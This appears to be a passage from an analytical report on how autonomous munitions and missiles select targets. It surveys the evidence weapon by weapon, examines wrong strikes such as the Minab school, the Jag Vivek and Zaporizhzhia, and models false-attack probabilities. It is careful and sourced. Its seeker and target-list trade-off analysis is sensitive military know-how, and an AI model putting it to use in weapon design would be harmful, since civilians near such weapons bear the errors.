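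If Granit missiles can divide targets among themselves by importance, Granit would be the earliest missile with a prioritised target list in the full sense, but the sourcing is poor. Popular accounts mostly repeat one another and can usually be traced to Russian designers and the Russian military press, who had good reason to make the missile sound formidable. No public test record appears to confirm the claim, which deserves little weight without trial results, and Granit is not known to have been used against a ship in war. A radio link between missiles is plausible for the period. Dividing targets by importance is harder to believe without evidence, because a 1980s radar seeker would have had to distinguish a carrier reliably from a tanker or a large escort.

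LRASM, the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, is far better documented. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it with the Office of Naval Research. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) describes its first free flight. On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released the missile over the sea range at Point Mugu, off southern California. The missile followed a pre-planned route until about halfway to its destination, then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet long, and hit it at the intended spot with an inert warhead. A fighter followed the missile throughout the flight.

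The flight's main purpose was to test how the missile flew and how its sensors and other subsystems worked, and DARPA lists the hit as an achievement beyond that. The announcement mentions only one ship, so the flight showed that the missile could find a moving ship without outside guidance, but not that it could choose correctly among several.

DARPA called LRASM autonomous in 2013. The Navy now writes, in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, that "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let the missile use imprecise information about a target's position to pinpoint specific targets. The two labels need not conflict, because DARPA was describing how the missile steers, while the Navy's term refers to the directive's category, which depends on what the operator selected.

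Critics object that this makes the label depend on something outsiders cannot see. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that a missile which finds, compares and picks out ships far from any human supervision is making the decision that matters, whatever its operators intended. The Navy would presumably reply that a missile programmed to hit one particular cruiser, and able to distinguish it from its escorts, is carrying out a person's choice.

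Which position is right depends on what the missile does when the intended ship has gone. The Navy's label is fair if the missile aborts, but Gubrud's argument is stronger if it can switch to another ship that nobody selected. The public descriptions don't establish which it does. Under the directive, the missile could keep the label even if it picked the carrier out of a flotilla that an operator had selected.

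The original air-launched version, the AGM-158C, reached the Air Force's B-1B bombers in 2018 and the Navy's F/A-18 fighters in 2019. An improved C-1 followed, and the Navy has been developing a longer-range C-3. The extra range makes the question about the missing ship more pressing, because the ship has more time to move before the missile arrives.

### Vehicles and other targets on land

Makers of loitering munitions use the word "autonomous" loosely. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes targets designated by the operator. Elbit also says the operator can stop an attack two seconds before impact. By contrast, a Korean newspaper reported in 2012 that the Devil Killer, a South Korean design, could find its target automatically during flight. It appears never to have won an order.

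Bode and Watts catalogued 24 munitions and found at least eight that makers or analysts say have some form of target recognition software. They could not verify the claims. Most makers also say that a person has to designate or confirm the target, so the software may do no more than draw a box round a vehicle on the operator's screen.

#### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, became famous because of one paragraph in a UN report. In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish weapons and advisers, began an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these were programmed to attack without a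 data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel's account is less definite than the news coverage, which presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The panel says that larger, remotely piloted drones *or* the autonomous weapons engaged the convoys, which leaves open how much either did. It describes how the weapons were programmed, but not which mode operators used in a given attack. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, points out that the panel does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel's listed sources for its account of the fighting include confidential military contacts and social media, so a reader cannot trace the claim.

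The same report lists an IAI Harpy among the weapons sent to the government side, which people arguing about the Kargu-2 usually overlook. It was identified in April 2020, and the panel names no country as responsible. A Harpy seeks radar signals and can attack without a link, and the panel credits autonomous weapons with helping to destroy Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles, which carry radars. This doesn't prove that anyone launched a Harpy in Libya. The panel also says that the Pantsirs suffered even when their crews relied on cameras alone, and a Harpy would not have found those vehicles.

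STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied this in June 2021, saying that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes the button. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advertising, which offered "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report, STM wrote in its brochures instead that the operator carries out the strike and that autonomy is for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM changed its wording rather than the drone, which seems right.

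STM's old advertising for the Kargu is less damning than it sounds. In a 2018 video, the company promised that the drone could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A weapon that flies to coordinates entered by a person is attacking a fixed location, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The same video showed the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck and then hitting it, but the company did not make clear who had chosen the truck.

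Turkish officials have said more than STM. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), military sources said that forces had used Kargu-2s in Libya several times, but that the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. The sources were anonymous and had an interest in saying that operators made that decision. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied any autonomous attack, but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey had the technology to field weapons capable of one.

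Forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, which could probably attack without a data link to its operator in at least one mode. Nobody has shown publicly that it selected a target autonomously there.

#### Lancet

The Lancet-3 is a 12-kilogram Russian munition that can circle for up to 40 minutes and has destroyed a great deal of Ukrainian artillery. Its maker, ZALA Aero, advertises it as able to locate and strike a given target autonomously. Rostec, the state corporation above ZALA, has gone further, saying it can "ferret out" targets independently.

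According to Defence Matters' *Ukraine intelligence exposes internals of Russian Lancet and Scalpel loitering munitions*, Ukraine's military intelligence service found that an operator guides the Lancet in real time, and that Russian developers are trying to add autonomous targeting. This account is more modest than the maker's, and it deserves more weight because Ukraine would have every reason to exaggerate the threat.

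In some strike videos, the Lancet's display names the type of vehicle instead of just showing that the weapon has locked on. SOFX, a military news site, took this as a sign of automatic recognition, and it probably is. But the label also suggests that an operator is meant to read it. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* more cautiously describes the software as helping the operator find and track targets while still relying on the operator's input.

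### Ukraine and Iran, 2024 to 2026

In Ukraine, a person picks the target for most drones that finish an attack by themselves. The operator marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone keeps pursuing it if jamming or a steep dive breaks the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses battlefield lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system now in the field has a human in the loop to a considerable extent. His remarks appear in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI improved particular functions, such as tracking and navigation, without making whole weapons autonomous.

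Accounts from Ukraine differ. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting targets in practically every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines. The disagreement is probably partly about wording. The same expert also describes software taking over when distance or delay keeps the operator from steering, which could mean that the software chooses a truck or only that it stays on one already chosen.

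Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is a clearer case of an official statement describing more autonomy than target lock. Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It also said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If so, software made the final decision in some of those attacks. The attacks were on military airfields, where almost any object shaped like a bomber would have been a bomber. The Swedish drone in the ALMA demonstration also relied on a map drawn by a person, according to TechRadar.

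The boldest claim from the Ukrainian side concerns a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relates that ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who stands to gain from a reputation for being first. Kyiv has not confirmed the account and officially fields no such weapons, and there seems to be no published footage or log to check. The account is technically plausible, but that is now weak evidence that it is true.

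The GOGOL-M is a Ukrainian drone that carries smaller attack drones. IISS's *UAVs* (2026), a survey from a London think tank, similarly reports claims that it can identify and engage targets autonomously, but says few technical details are confirmed.

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can select its own targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. IISS notes that several V2Us reportedly circled together before striking in one attack, and that the wreckage had brightly coloured wing markings. It suggests that the markings may have let the drones see and avoid one another, which would be a basic form of coordination without radio. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators also found recognition software in a smaller drone that killed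 three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, but it can be ambiguous. Software that recognises vehicles could be there to choose a target or to keep tracking one that an operator chose. A missing antenna is stronger evidence, since a drone that cannot receive orders had nobody steering it at the end of its flight, but it may have been flying to preset coordinates rather than choosing a target.

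The evidence for cruise missiles is thinner still. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russian drones and cruise missiles able to search for and choose targets have appeared, but elsewhere it describes full autonomy as one remaining step, which Russia could take with existing hardware. Its argument about motive is persuasive. Russia struggles to hit moving targets far behind the front because it lacks a large satellite or relay network, and a cheap weapon that finds its own targets would get round that. According to the study, even a 25% error rate would not matter much to an attacker with enough of these weapons, though the errors would endanger people on the ground.

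No reliable public account appears to describe a munition choosing its own target in the 2026 Iran war. Small Wars Journal describes the AI used in that war as a step less autonomous than in the alleged Chasiv Yar test, because the software assists with targeting while people make the final decision.

### The evidence, weapon by weapon

"Combat" in the last column means that somebody used the weapon in war, which is not proof that it selected a target there.

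| Weapon | What it seeks | Who picks the individual target | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars on loaded frequencies | The weapon | Maker's claim; use in this mode unconfirmed |
| Harpy NG | A designated radar, then a secondary target | The operator first; the switch follows loaded rules | Maker's claim |
| Harop | Air defences and other targets seen on video | The operator | Maker's claim; combat in 2016 and 2020 |
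| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Ships in a search area | The weapon, if it had to search | Historical accounts; no combat |
| P-700 Granit | Ships in a fleet | The missiles, in the popular story | Poorly sourced accounts; no known combat against ships |
| LRASM | Particular warships | The operator, by the Navy's label | Official statement; 2013 test against one ship |
| Golden Horde bombs | Targets on a test range | Software, under planners' rules | Official test reports, 2020 and 2021 |
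| ALMA drone | Military vehicles | Software, under priorities that people set | Demonstration, January 2026 |
| Kargu-2 | Vehicles, equipment and people | Disputed | Changing maker's claims; UN report; combat, mode unknown |
| Lancet-3 | Artillery, armour and air defences | The operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Maker's claim of more; combat |
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | Whatever the operator marks | The operator | Users' accounts; combat |
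| Spiderweb drones | Parked military aircraft | Operators, with software taking over for some | Official statement; combat |
| Chasiv Yar drones | Soldiers | The weapons, allegedly | One developer's claim of combat |
| V2U | Not publicly established | The weapon, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Official statement by an opponent; wreckage; combat |

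## How have such weapons struck the wrong thing?

In the worst of the well-documented wrong strikes by these and related weapons, people loaded the wrong target and the missiles flew to it accurately. Most of the well-documented cases did not involve sophisticated software choosing the wrong target. Prevention depends on finding where the fault lay, because improving the seeker won't correct a bad target list, and even a carefully written list doesn't help much if the seeker accepts anything of roughly the right size.

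Each of these five cases shows a fault that a weapon with a ranked target list could also have, though not every weapon involved carried one.

| Case | What people wanted to hit | What the weapon hit | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | One building, recorded as a naval facility | That building, which was a school | The list |
| *Jag Vivek*, 1988 | A target hulk | A freighter near the missile's path | Recognition, and a firing range that wasn't empty |
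| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | A British ship, probably a carrier | A container ship full of helicopters | Probably a switch after decoys |
| B-52, 1991 | An Iraqi gun radar | An American bomber's tail | Disputed |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A gas station | A wall near people sheltering | The choice of target, then the flight |

(The Golden Horde test of December 2020 had its fault in yet another place, between the software that chose targets and the part that steered.)

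### Minab: the list was wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This count comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials have put the death toll at 175 or more.

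The evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk is about as strong as it can be without a published report. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026), in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, located a video that shows a missile hitting the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school, with a huge plume of smoke in the school's direction. Experts told them the missile looked like a Tomahawk. The video doesn't show the strike on the school, and nobody could confirm where Iranian state television had found the Tomahawk fragments it showed. But the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and the officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg attributed the strike to two of them.

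Both missiles seem to have gone where planners sent them. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN investigators concluded the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out an errant missile or spillover from the attack on the base. No public evidence suggests that a seeker picked the building or that anyone retargeted the missiles in flight. Minab is therefore a better example of a problem with how people make target lists than of an autonomous weapon going wrong.

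#### How a school stayed on the list

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest, and it had its own entrance. The watchtowers had also been removed, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink, according to the *New York Times*'s review of the imagery, reported by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*. A satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

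The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still had the building coded as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the coordinates from the DIA's data. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

Several things then made it less likely that anyone would notice. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff used Maven, a targeting and command system made by Palantir, to do in minutes much of the preparation of target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site.

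Some staff also expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. In March they told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was an unlikely cause and that this was probably an ordinary human error. By September, officials close to the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The mistake had been in a database for years before anyone fed it into Maven, so the software didn't create it, but people who thought the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves.

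The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, reports that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits less well with the explanation that the building had an old label, though both may have played a part. The Pentagon's report could presumably settle the matter, but it still appears to be unpublished. In October, officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

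#### What would have stopped it

Narrowing the entry wouldn't have helped, because it was already a single building. Stricter recognition would have made no difference or made the strike more certain, since a seeker that compared the scene with a stored picture would have confirmed that this was the building the planners meant. No fallback action was triggered, because the missiles always had a target. A current Tomahawk can take new orders in flight, but a controller needs a reason to doubt the old ones.

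That leaves a human check before launch. The officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have been enough to raise questions about the site. Their caution is fair, but a good check of recent commercial images should have found the painted playground. The check could also be partly automatic. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* mentions experts who hope for software that compares targets with public websites such as Google Maps and passes any anomaly to a person. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. Some staff had thought Maven already did roughly this.

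Adding checkers doesn't help if each assumes that another has done the work. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin, an explanation that would also fit Minab almost exactly.

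### *Jag Vivek*: the seeker accepted the wrong ship

On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS *Constellation* fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an old hulk on a US Navy range off Hawaii. The missile, which finds ships by radar, instead hit the *Jag Vivek*, an Indian freighter on its way to Singapore. The missile carried no explosive, but it killed a crewman.

The Navy gave an unusually plain explanation of the accident within a day. It said the missile had flown "close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" for its seeker to home in on the freighter instead of the hulk (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1*, 1988). The Navy also opened an inquiry, but the findings don't appear to be public.

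It is less clear who let the freighter get there. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean with four days' notice, and it said the *Jag Vivek* was inside the closed area. The ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, replied that the missile range had given him a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the impact, had told him he was out of danger. *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports both accounts. Both could be true, because a freighter making 12 knots covers eight nautical miles in 40 minutes, while a Harpoon had a nominal range of 65 miles. The ship might have left what one person considered the danger area and still have been well within the missile's reach.

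The *Jag Vivek* must have been near the line of fire when the pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships. At 684 miles an hour, the missile would have needed less than six minutes to fly its full range, and a freighter moves little more than a mile in that time, so old information about the target can't explain this accident.

The seeker probably worked as designed. A radar seeker of the 1980s was built to detect a large metal object on the sea, and a freighter fits that description as well as a hulk does. The people involved wanted to hit one particular object, but the missile's target description was much closer to a type of object. They relied on their procedures to make sure that only one such object was in front of the missile.

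The American directive on autonomous weapons still relies on such procedures when it classifies weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. In 1988 the Navy closed the area and broadcast warnings, and its standard practice was to survey the range before firing. These precautions failed in peacetime, on the Navy's own range, with controllers who could talk to the freighter by radio. A navy at war would usually have less control over who was in the area.

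A stricter recognition rule would have done little to prevent the strike with the technology of the time. The *Jag Vivek* was 550 feet long, according to the newspaper, and may well have given a stronger echo than the hulk. Changing the fallback would not have helped either, because the missile had detected an object that met its seeker's criteria.

A smaller search area was the better option. Seekers search widely because warships move, but a hulk hardly does, so the Navy could have set the seeker to switch on late and search only near the hulk's position. The exercise would have lost very little except some realism. Checking the range by aircraft just before launch would probably have worked too.

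### *Atlantic Conveyor*: a missile that flew on after a decoy

A seeker can also start with the right object and end with another. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets approached a group of British ships about 90 miles north-east of Stanley. They launched two Exocets, French anti-ship missiles with radar seekers, from 30 miles away. Two aircraft carriers lay in the missiles' path, close to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. The warships fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that give a false radar echo. At least one missile hit the container ship, which burned, and twelve men died. *HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk*, an account on a naval history site, reports one hit and doesn't explain what happened to the second missile, though other accounts report two hits.

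An Exocet undoubtedly hit the ship, but the chaff's role is an inference. The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* was among the ships that fired chaff, and *Falklands War 1982 Photos*, a page on a website about the frigate, says that hers "may have diverted the missile away from us and towards her". People connected with the frigate had no obvious motive to invent this. Another research site, *Atlantic Conveyor*, adds that a strong wind spread the chaff north-east and that the carrier HMS *Hermes* had ordered the container ship onto a course of 040 degrees, also roughly north-east. This fits the decoy explanation but doesn't prove it. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was 212 metres long, so the missiles might simply have homed in on a very large ship, as the Harpoon later did off Hawaii.

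If the decoy explanation is right, the sequence was something like this. The seeker locked on to a warship, then switched to the chaff because it gave a more attractive echo. The missile flew into the cloud, where there was nothing solid to set off the warhead, and came out with its seeker still running. The next large echo was the container ship. The flight took about three minutes, and nobody could have called the missiles back.

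The *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying military helicopters, and the fire destroyed ten of them, including three large Chinooks, so British troops had to cross the islands on foot. Argentina gained a good deal from the diversion, if there was one. But the seeker could not detect what the ship carried, and it would have treated a hospital ship in the same position the same way.

A different fallback would have made the clearest difference in this case. A missile that dived into the sea after losing its first target would have spared the container ship. But any warship could have defeated such a missile with a cloud of metal strips, so it is hard to imagine a navy buying it. A more realistic rule would let the missile search again only near where it lost the first ship. Even that might not have spared the container ship, because the ships were sailing close together.

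Naming one ship on the list would have helped only if the seeker could tell ships apart, and in 1982 it probably couldn't. The British also made the mistake of not fitting the *Atlantic Conveyor* with decoys, because time was short, officials didn't class it as a high-value ship, and there was a dispute over whether arming a civilian vessel was legal.

### The B-52: one broad category for many radars

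The B-52 story needs more caution because there appears to be no public official account of it. During the 1991 Gulf War, a blast tore off much of an American B-52's tail as the bomber flew low over Iraq at night. The crew landed in Saudi Arabia, and the plane later flew with the name "In HARM's Way" painted on its nose. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar transmissions. Ground crews could establish only that fire from the ground was highly unlikely, according to *Why the B-52 bomber no longer activates its tail guns*, an article on the popular military site We Are The Mighty.

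The War Zone, in an article on the bomber's damaged tail, favours the explanation that the crew of an escorting F-4G detected the radar of a real Iraqi anti-aircraft gun and fired a HARM without first identifying the exact type of radar. The threat library grouped many gun radars under one general heading because their signals were so similar. The radar that aimed the B-52's tail guns had a similar signal and fell under the same heading, so the missile could home on it instead. Others think that the missile homed on the bomber's missile-warning radar. Still others think that the F-4G's crew mistook the bomber for an Iraqi gun, in which case the crew, not the missile, chose the wrong target.

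The same damage could therefore result from a fault in the seeker's profile or a fault in the crew's judgement, and nobody can tell which without launch records. Newer weapons will have the same problem unless they keep a record that survives the explosion or send one out beforehand.

If the favoured explanation is right, a narrower target profile would have protected the bomber, but it might also have missed guns that were shooting at it. Checking who else was transmitting nearby would have had a smaller drawback. The planners knew that friendly radars would be below, because the F-4Gs were there to escort the bombers. The Harpy could also mistake a friendly radar for a target.

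### Zaporizhzhia: people chose the station, software chose the tank

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, pieced together what happened from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. One of these experts, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, calls it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone that selected its own target.

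The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. The evidence that it flew without a pilot is fairly good. Investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for receiving orders, and about six aircraft flew together without any of them transmitting. The drone carried a small commercial Nvidia computer. Its contents weren't encrypted, so investigators could see terrain pictures for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise, including propane tanks.

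All of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the *Times* article. That drone probably carried the same equipment as the others, but outsiders have to take the Ukrainian team's word for it.

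According to the Ukrainian account, Russian operators picked that gas station before launch, so people decided to attack a place where civilians go, without any involvement from software. Air-defence officials in the city say Russia has been testing these drones on gas stations and recruitment centres.

Near the station, the software was to look for a type of object to hit, most likely a propane tank, inside an area that people had drawn. The last entry on the river-crossing list worked in much the same way, but its area was far larger.

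The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also reports that the drone never reached its intended target.

So the software's choice of a propane tank as its target, the new and alarming part of the story, didn't kill these three people. An older drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. The computer was also steering, and a pilot with a video feed might have seen the building and flown around it. But the pilot would then have flown the drone into a gas station, and if it had reached a full propane tank, it might well have killed more people.

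A stricter recognition rule would have changed nothing here, since nothing suggests that the software mistook one object for another. The target list was already narrow, and cutting it to a single tank would have sent the drone along much the same route. A safer design might have kept the warhead from going off before the drone reached its target, but a drone full of explosive falling into a street is also dangerous. A decision not to attack the station would have prevented the deaths, but the people who could have made that decision chose to attack.

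### Where learned recognition fails differently

The Harpoon and the Exocet are decades old, and their seekers were crude by today's standards, but they are still worth studying because their faults were easy to foresee. Anyone who knew that a seeker was looking for a strong radar echo on the sea could list what else would match, starting with freighters and ferries. The US Navy certainly knew this, and a missile still hit a freighter on the Navy's own range. Knowing what a seeker will mistake for its target is only useful if people can keep those things out of its way.

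With machine-learned recognition, people lose some of that understanding. Kramer explains that traditional software follows rules a person wrote, while a learning system derives its own from large amounts of data. This helps the system cope with situations nobody planned for, but it also means nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Software trained on thousands of images could probably tell a freighter from a warship most of the time. Some experts quoted by Kramer go further and argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot identify what it will hit. That argument is reasonable for the *Jag Vivek*, but it does not apply to Minab, where recognising the building correctly did not protect it, or to a gas station that somebody chose on purpose.

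The drawback is that nobody can list everything else the software will match. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the names of the categories in the drone's code, but a name such as "propane tank" shows only what the designers meant. The software might accept something closer to "pale cylinder lying on its side", which would include a water tank or the back of a milk lorry. (This example is invented, and nobody outside the project knows what the real software accepts.) Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality". If so, its designers also chose what a gas station looks like, and anything they left out of their simulated streets would be new to the software in a real one.

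A learned profile can also change between attacks. For years, Harpoon missiles all confused hulks and freighters in much the same way, so navies had time to learn about the error and plan around it. Retraining a learned system may remove one error and introduce another, which people near the target would be the first to discover.

According to Tom's Hardware, propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia now have plastic sheeting around them at odd angles to disrupt this kind of recognition by the drones' software, and the city also has about 240 miles of netting. The sheeting may well save some tanks, but a drone that can't find a tank still has a warhead and some battery left, and what it does next depends on a fallback that nobody outside Russia has described. It might crash in the road, or it might attack the next most tank-like object on the street, much as the Exocets seem to have flown through the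 chaff and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

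## How likely is a wrong attack, and what changes the odds?

A weapon whose software classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly can still make more wrong attacks than correct ones. Most areas hold far more civilian vehicles than targets, and one error is enough for a munition with a single warhead to hit the wrong vehicle. The odds depend on the software's accuracy, but also on the number of look-alikes, the length of the target list and the size of the search area, all of which planners can influence.

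### Two launchers and 200 trucks

Suppose a munition searches 100 square kilometres for one model of rocket launcher. There are two launchers in the area on average, and the software recognises each with probability 0.9. There are also 200 civilian trucks and buses of about the right size, and the software wrongly accepts each with probability 0.01. The munition attacks the first object it accepts. (All these numbers are invented.)

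If the munition flew the whole search without attacking, it would accept an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 launchers and 200 × 0.01 = 2 civilian vehicles. Call these numbers T and F. If encounters are random and independent, the chance of a false attack is

F/(F+T) × (1 − e^−(F+T))

The first factor is the share of expected acceptances that are false, which is 2 out of 3.8, or 53%. Because real and false acceptances come in random order, this is also the chance that the first acceptance is false. The second factor is the chance that the munition accepts anything at all. With 3.8 acceptances expected, the chance of none is e^−3.8, or about 2%, so the second factor is about 98%. Multiplying the two gives about a 51% chance of a false attack, which leaves 46% for a correct attack and 2% for no attack.

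*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives this formula and a version for exactly one target. Fixing the number of targets changes the odds slightly, but they stay close to even. If there were always exactly two launchers in the area, instead of two on average, the chance of a false attack would be 46% and that of a correct one 54%.

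An overall accuracy figure does not show this. The software in this example classifies 98.9% of the 202 objects correctly, but a program that rejected every object would score 99.0%.

Surveying the whole area before choosing a target, as the drone in the Swedish demonstration did, doesn't necessarily make a wrong attack less likely. If the software has labelled both a launcher and a bus as launchers, ranking by target type cannot separate them. The odds improve only if real launchers tend to get higher confidence scores than objects mistaken for launchers.

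### Look-alikes, list length and area

| Case | T | F | False attack | Correct attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 | 2 | 51% | 46% | 2% |
| False acceptance cut to 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9% | 78% | 14% |
| Five target types listed, four of them absent | 1.8 | 10 | 85% | 15% | Under 1% |
| One launcher expected, 100 km² searched | 0.9 | 2 | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| One launcher expected, 10 km² searched around it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12% | 55% | 33% |

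Cutting false acceptance from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the share of non-targets correctly rejected only from 99% to 99.9%, but it would lower the chance of a false attack from 51% to 9%. Recognising every launcher, with no change in false acceptance, would lower that chance only from 51% to 49%. The false acceptance rate is therefore more important for a buyer to know than how often the software finds the target.

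Searching an area with 20 look-alikes instead of 200 reduces false attacks as much as a tenfold improvement in the software. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) illustrates this by comparing a search for a Scud missile launcher in a desert with a search for a command van near a highway junction. The search for the van produces far more false attacks, even with the same seeker. A weapon has no single false-attack rate, because the rate depends on the target and its surroundings.

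Each target type added to the list brings its own chance of error. In Jacques's equations, the chance of wrongly accepting a civilian vehicle is the sum of the chances of mistaking it for each type on the list. With five types at 0.01 each, F rises from 2 to 10. If the four added types are absent, T stays at 1.8 and 85% of searches end in a false attack. If two of each are present, T rises to 9 and the chance of a false attack is about 53%, much as it was with one type. A longer list is therefore a problem when planners add types "just in case", because those targets are probably absent.

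The low-priority targets on a list may also be the ones most easily confused with non-targets. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, simulated munitions that searched for high-priority targets, such as missile launchers or tanks, and low-priority ones, such as buses or cargo trucks. Gillen assumed that the software would mistake a non-target for a low-priority target twice as often as for a high-priority one, to allow for non-targets that look more like low-priority targets. This ratio is a sensible assumption, but it was not measured.

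Searching a smaller area helps only if planners have some idea where the target is. The last two rows of the table assume they do, so searching a tenth of the area removes nine-tenths of the look-alikes but not the launcher. (The 33% chance of no attack is high mainly because "one expected" allows for there being none. With exactly one launcher present, the chances are 82% correct, 10% false and 8% no attack.) If planners have no idea where the launchers are and search a random tenth of the original area, T and F shrink together. The chance of a false attack drops to 17% and the chance of a correct one to 15%, so any attack that does happen is as likely to be wrong as before.

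### The price of fewer false attacks

Much of the public research on this trade-off comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school, in the early 2000s. Jacques calls the false-attack rate the "single most critical factor" in the success of munitions that search wide areas. In a search of 50 square kilometres for one target, the chance of success starts to fall quickly once the software would falsely accept more than about one object per 100 square kilometres. The launcher example has twice that rate.

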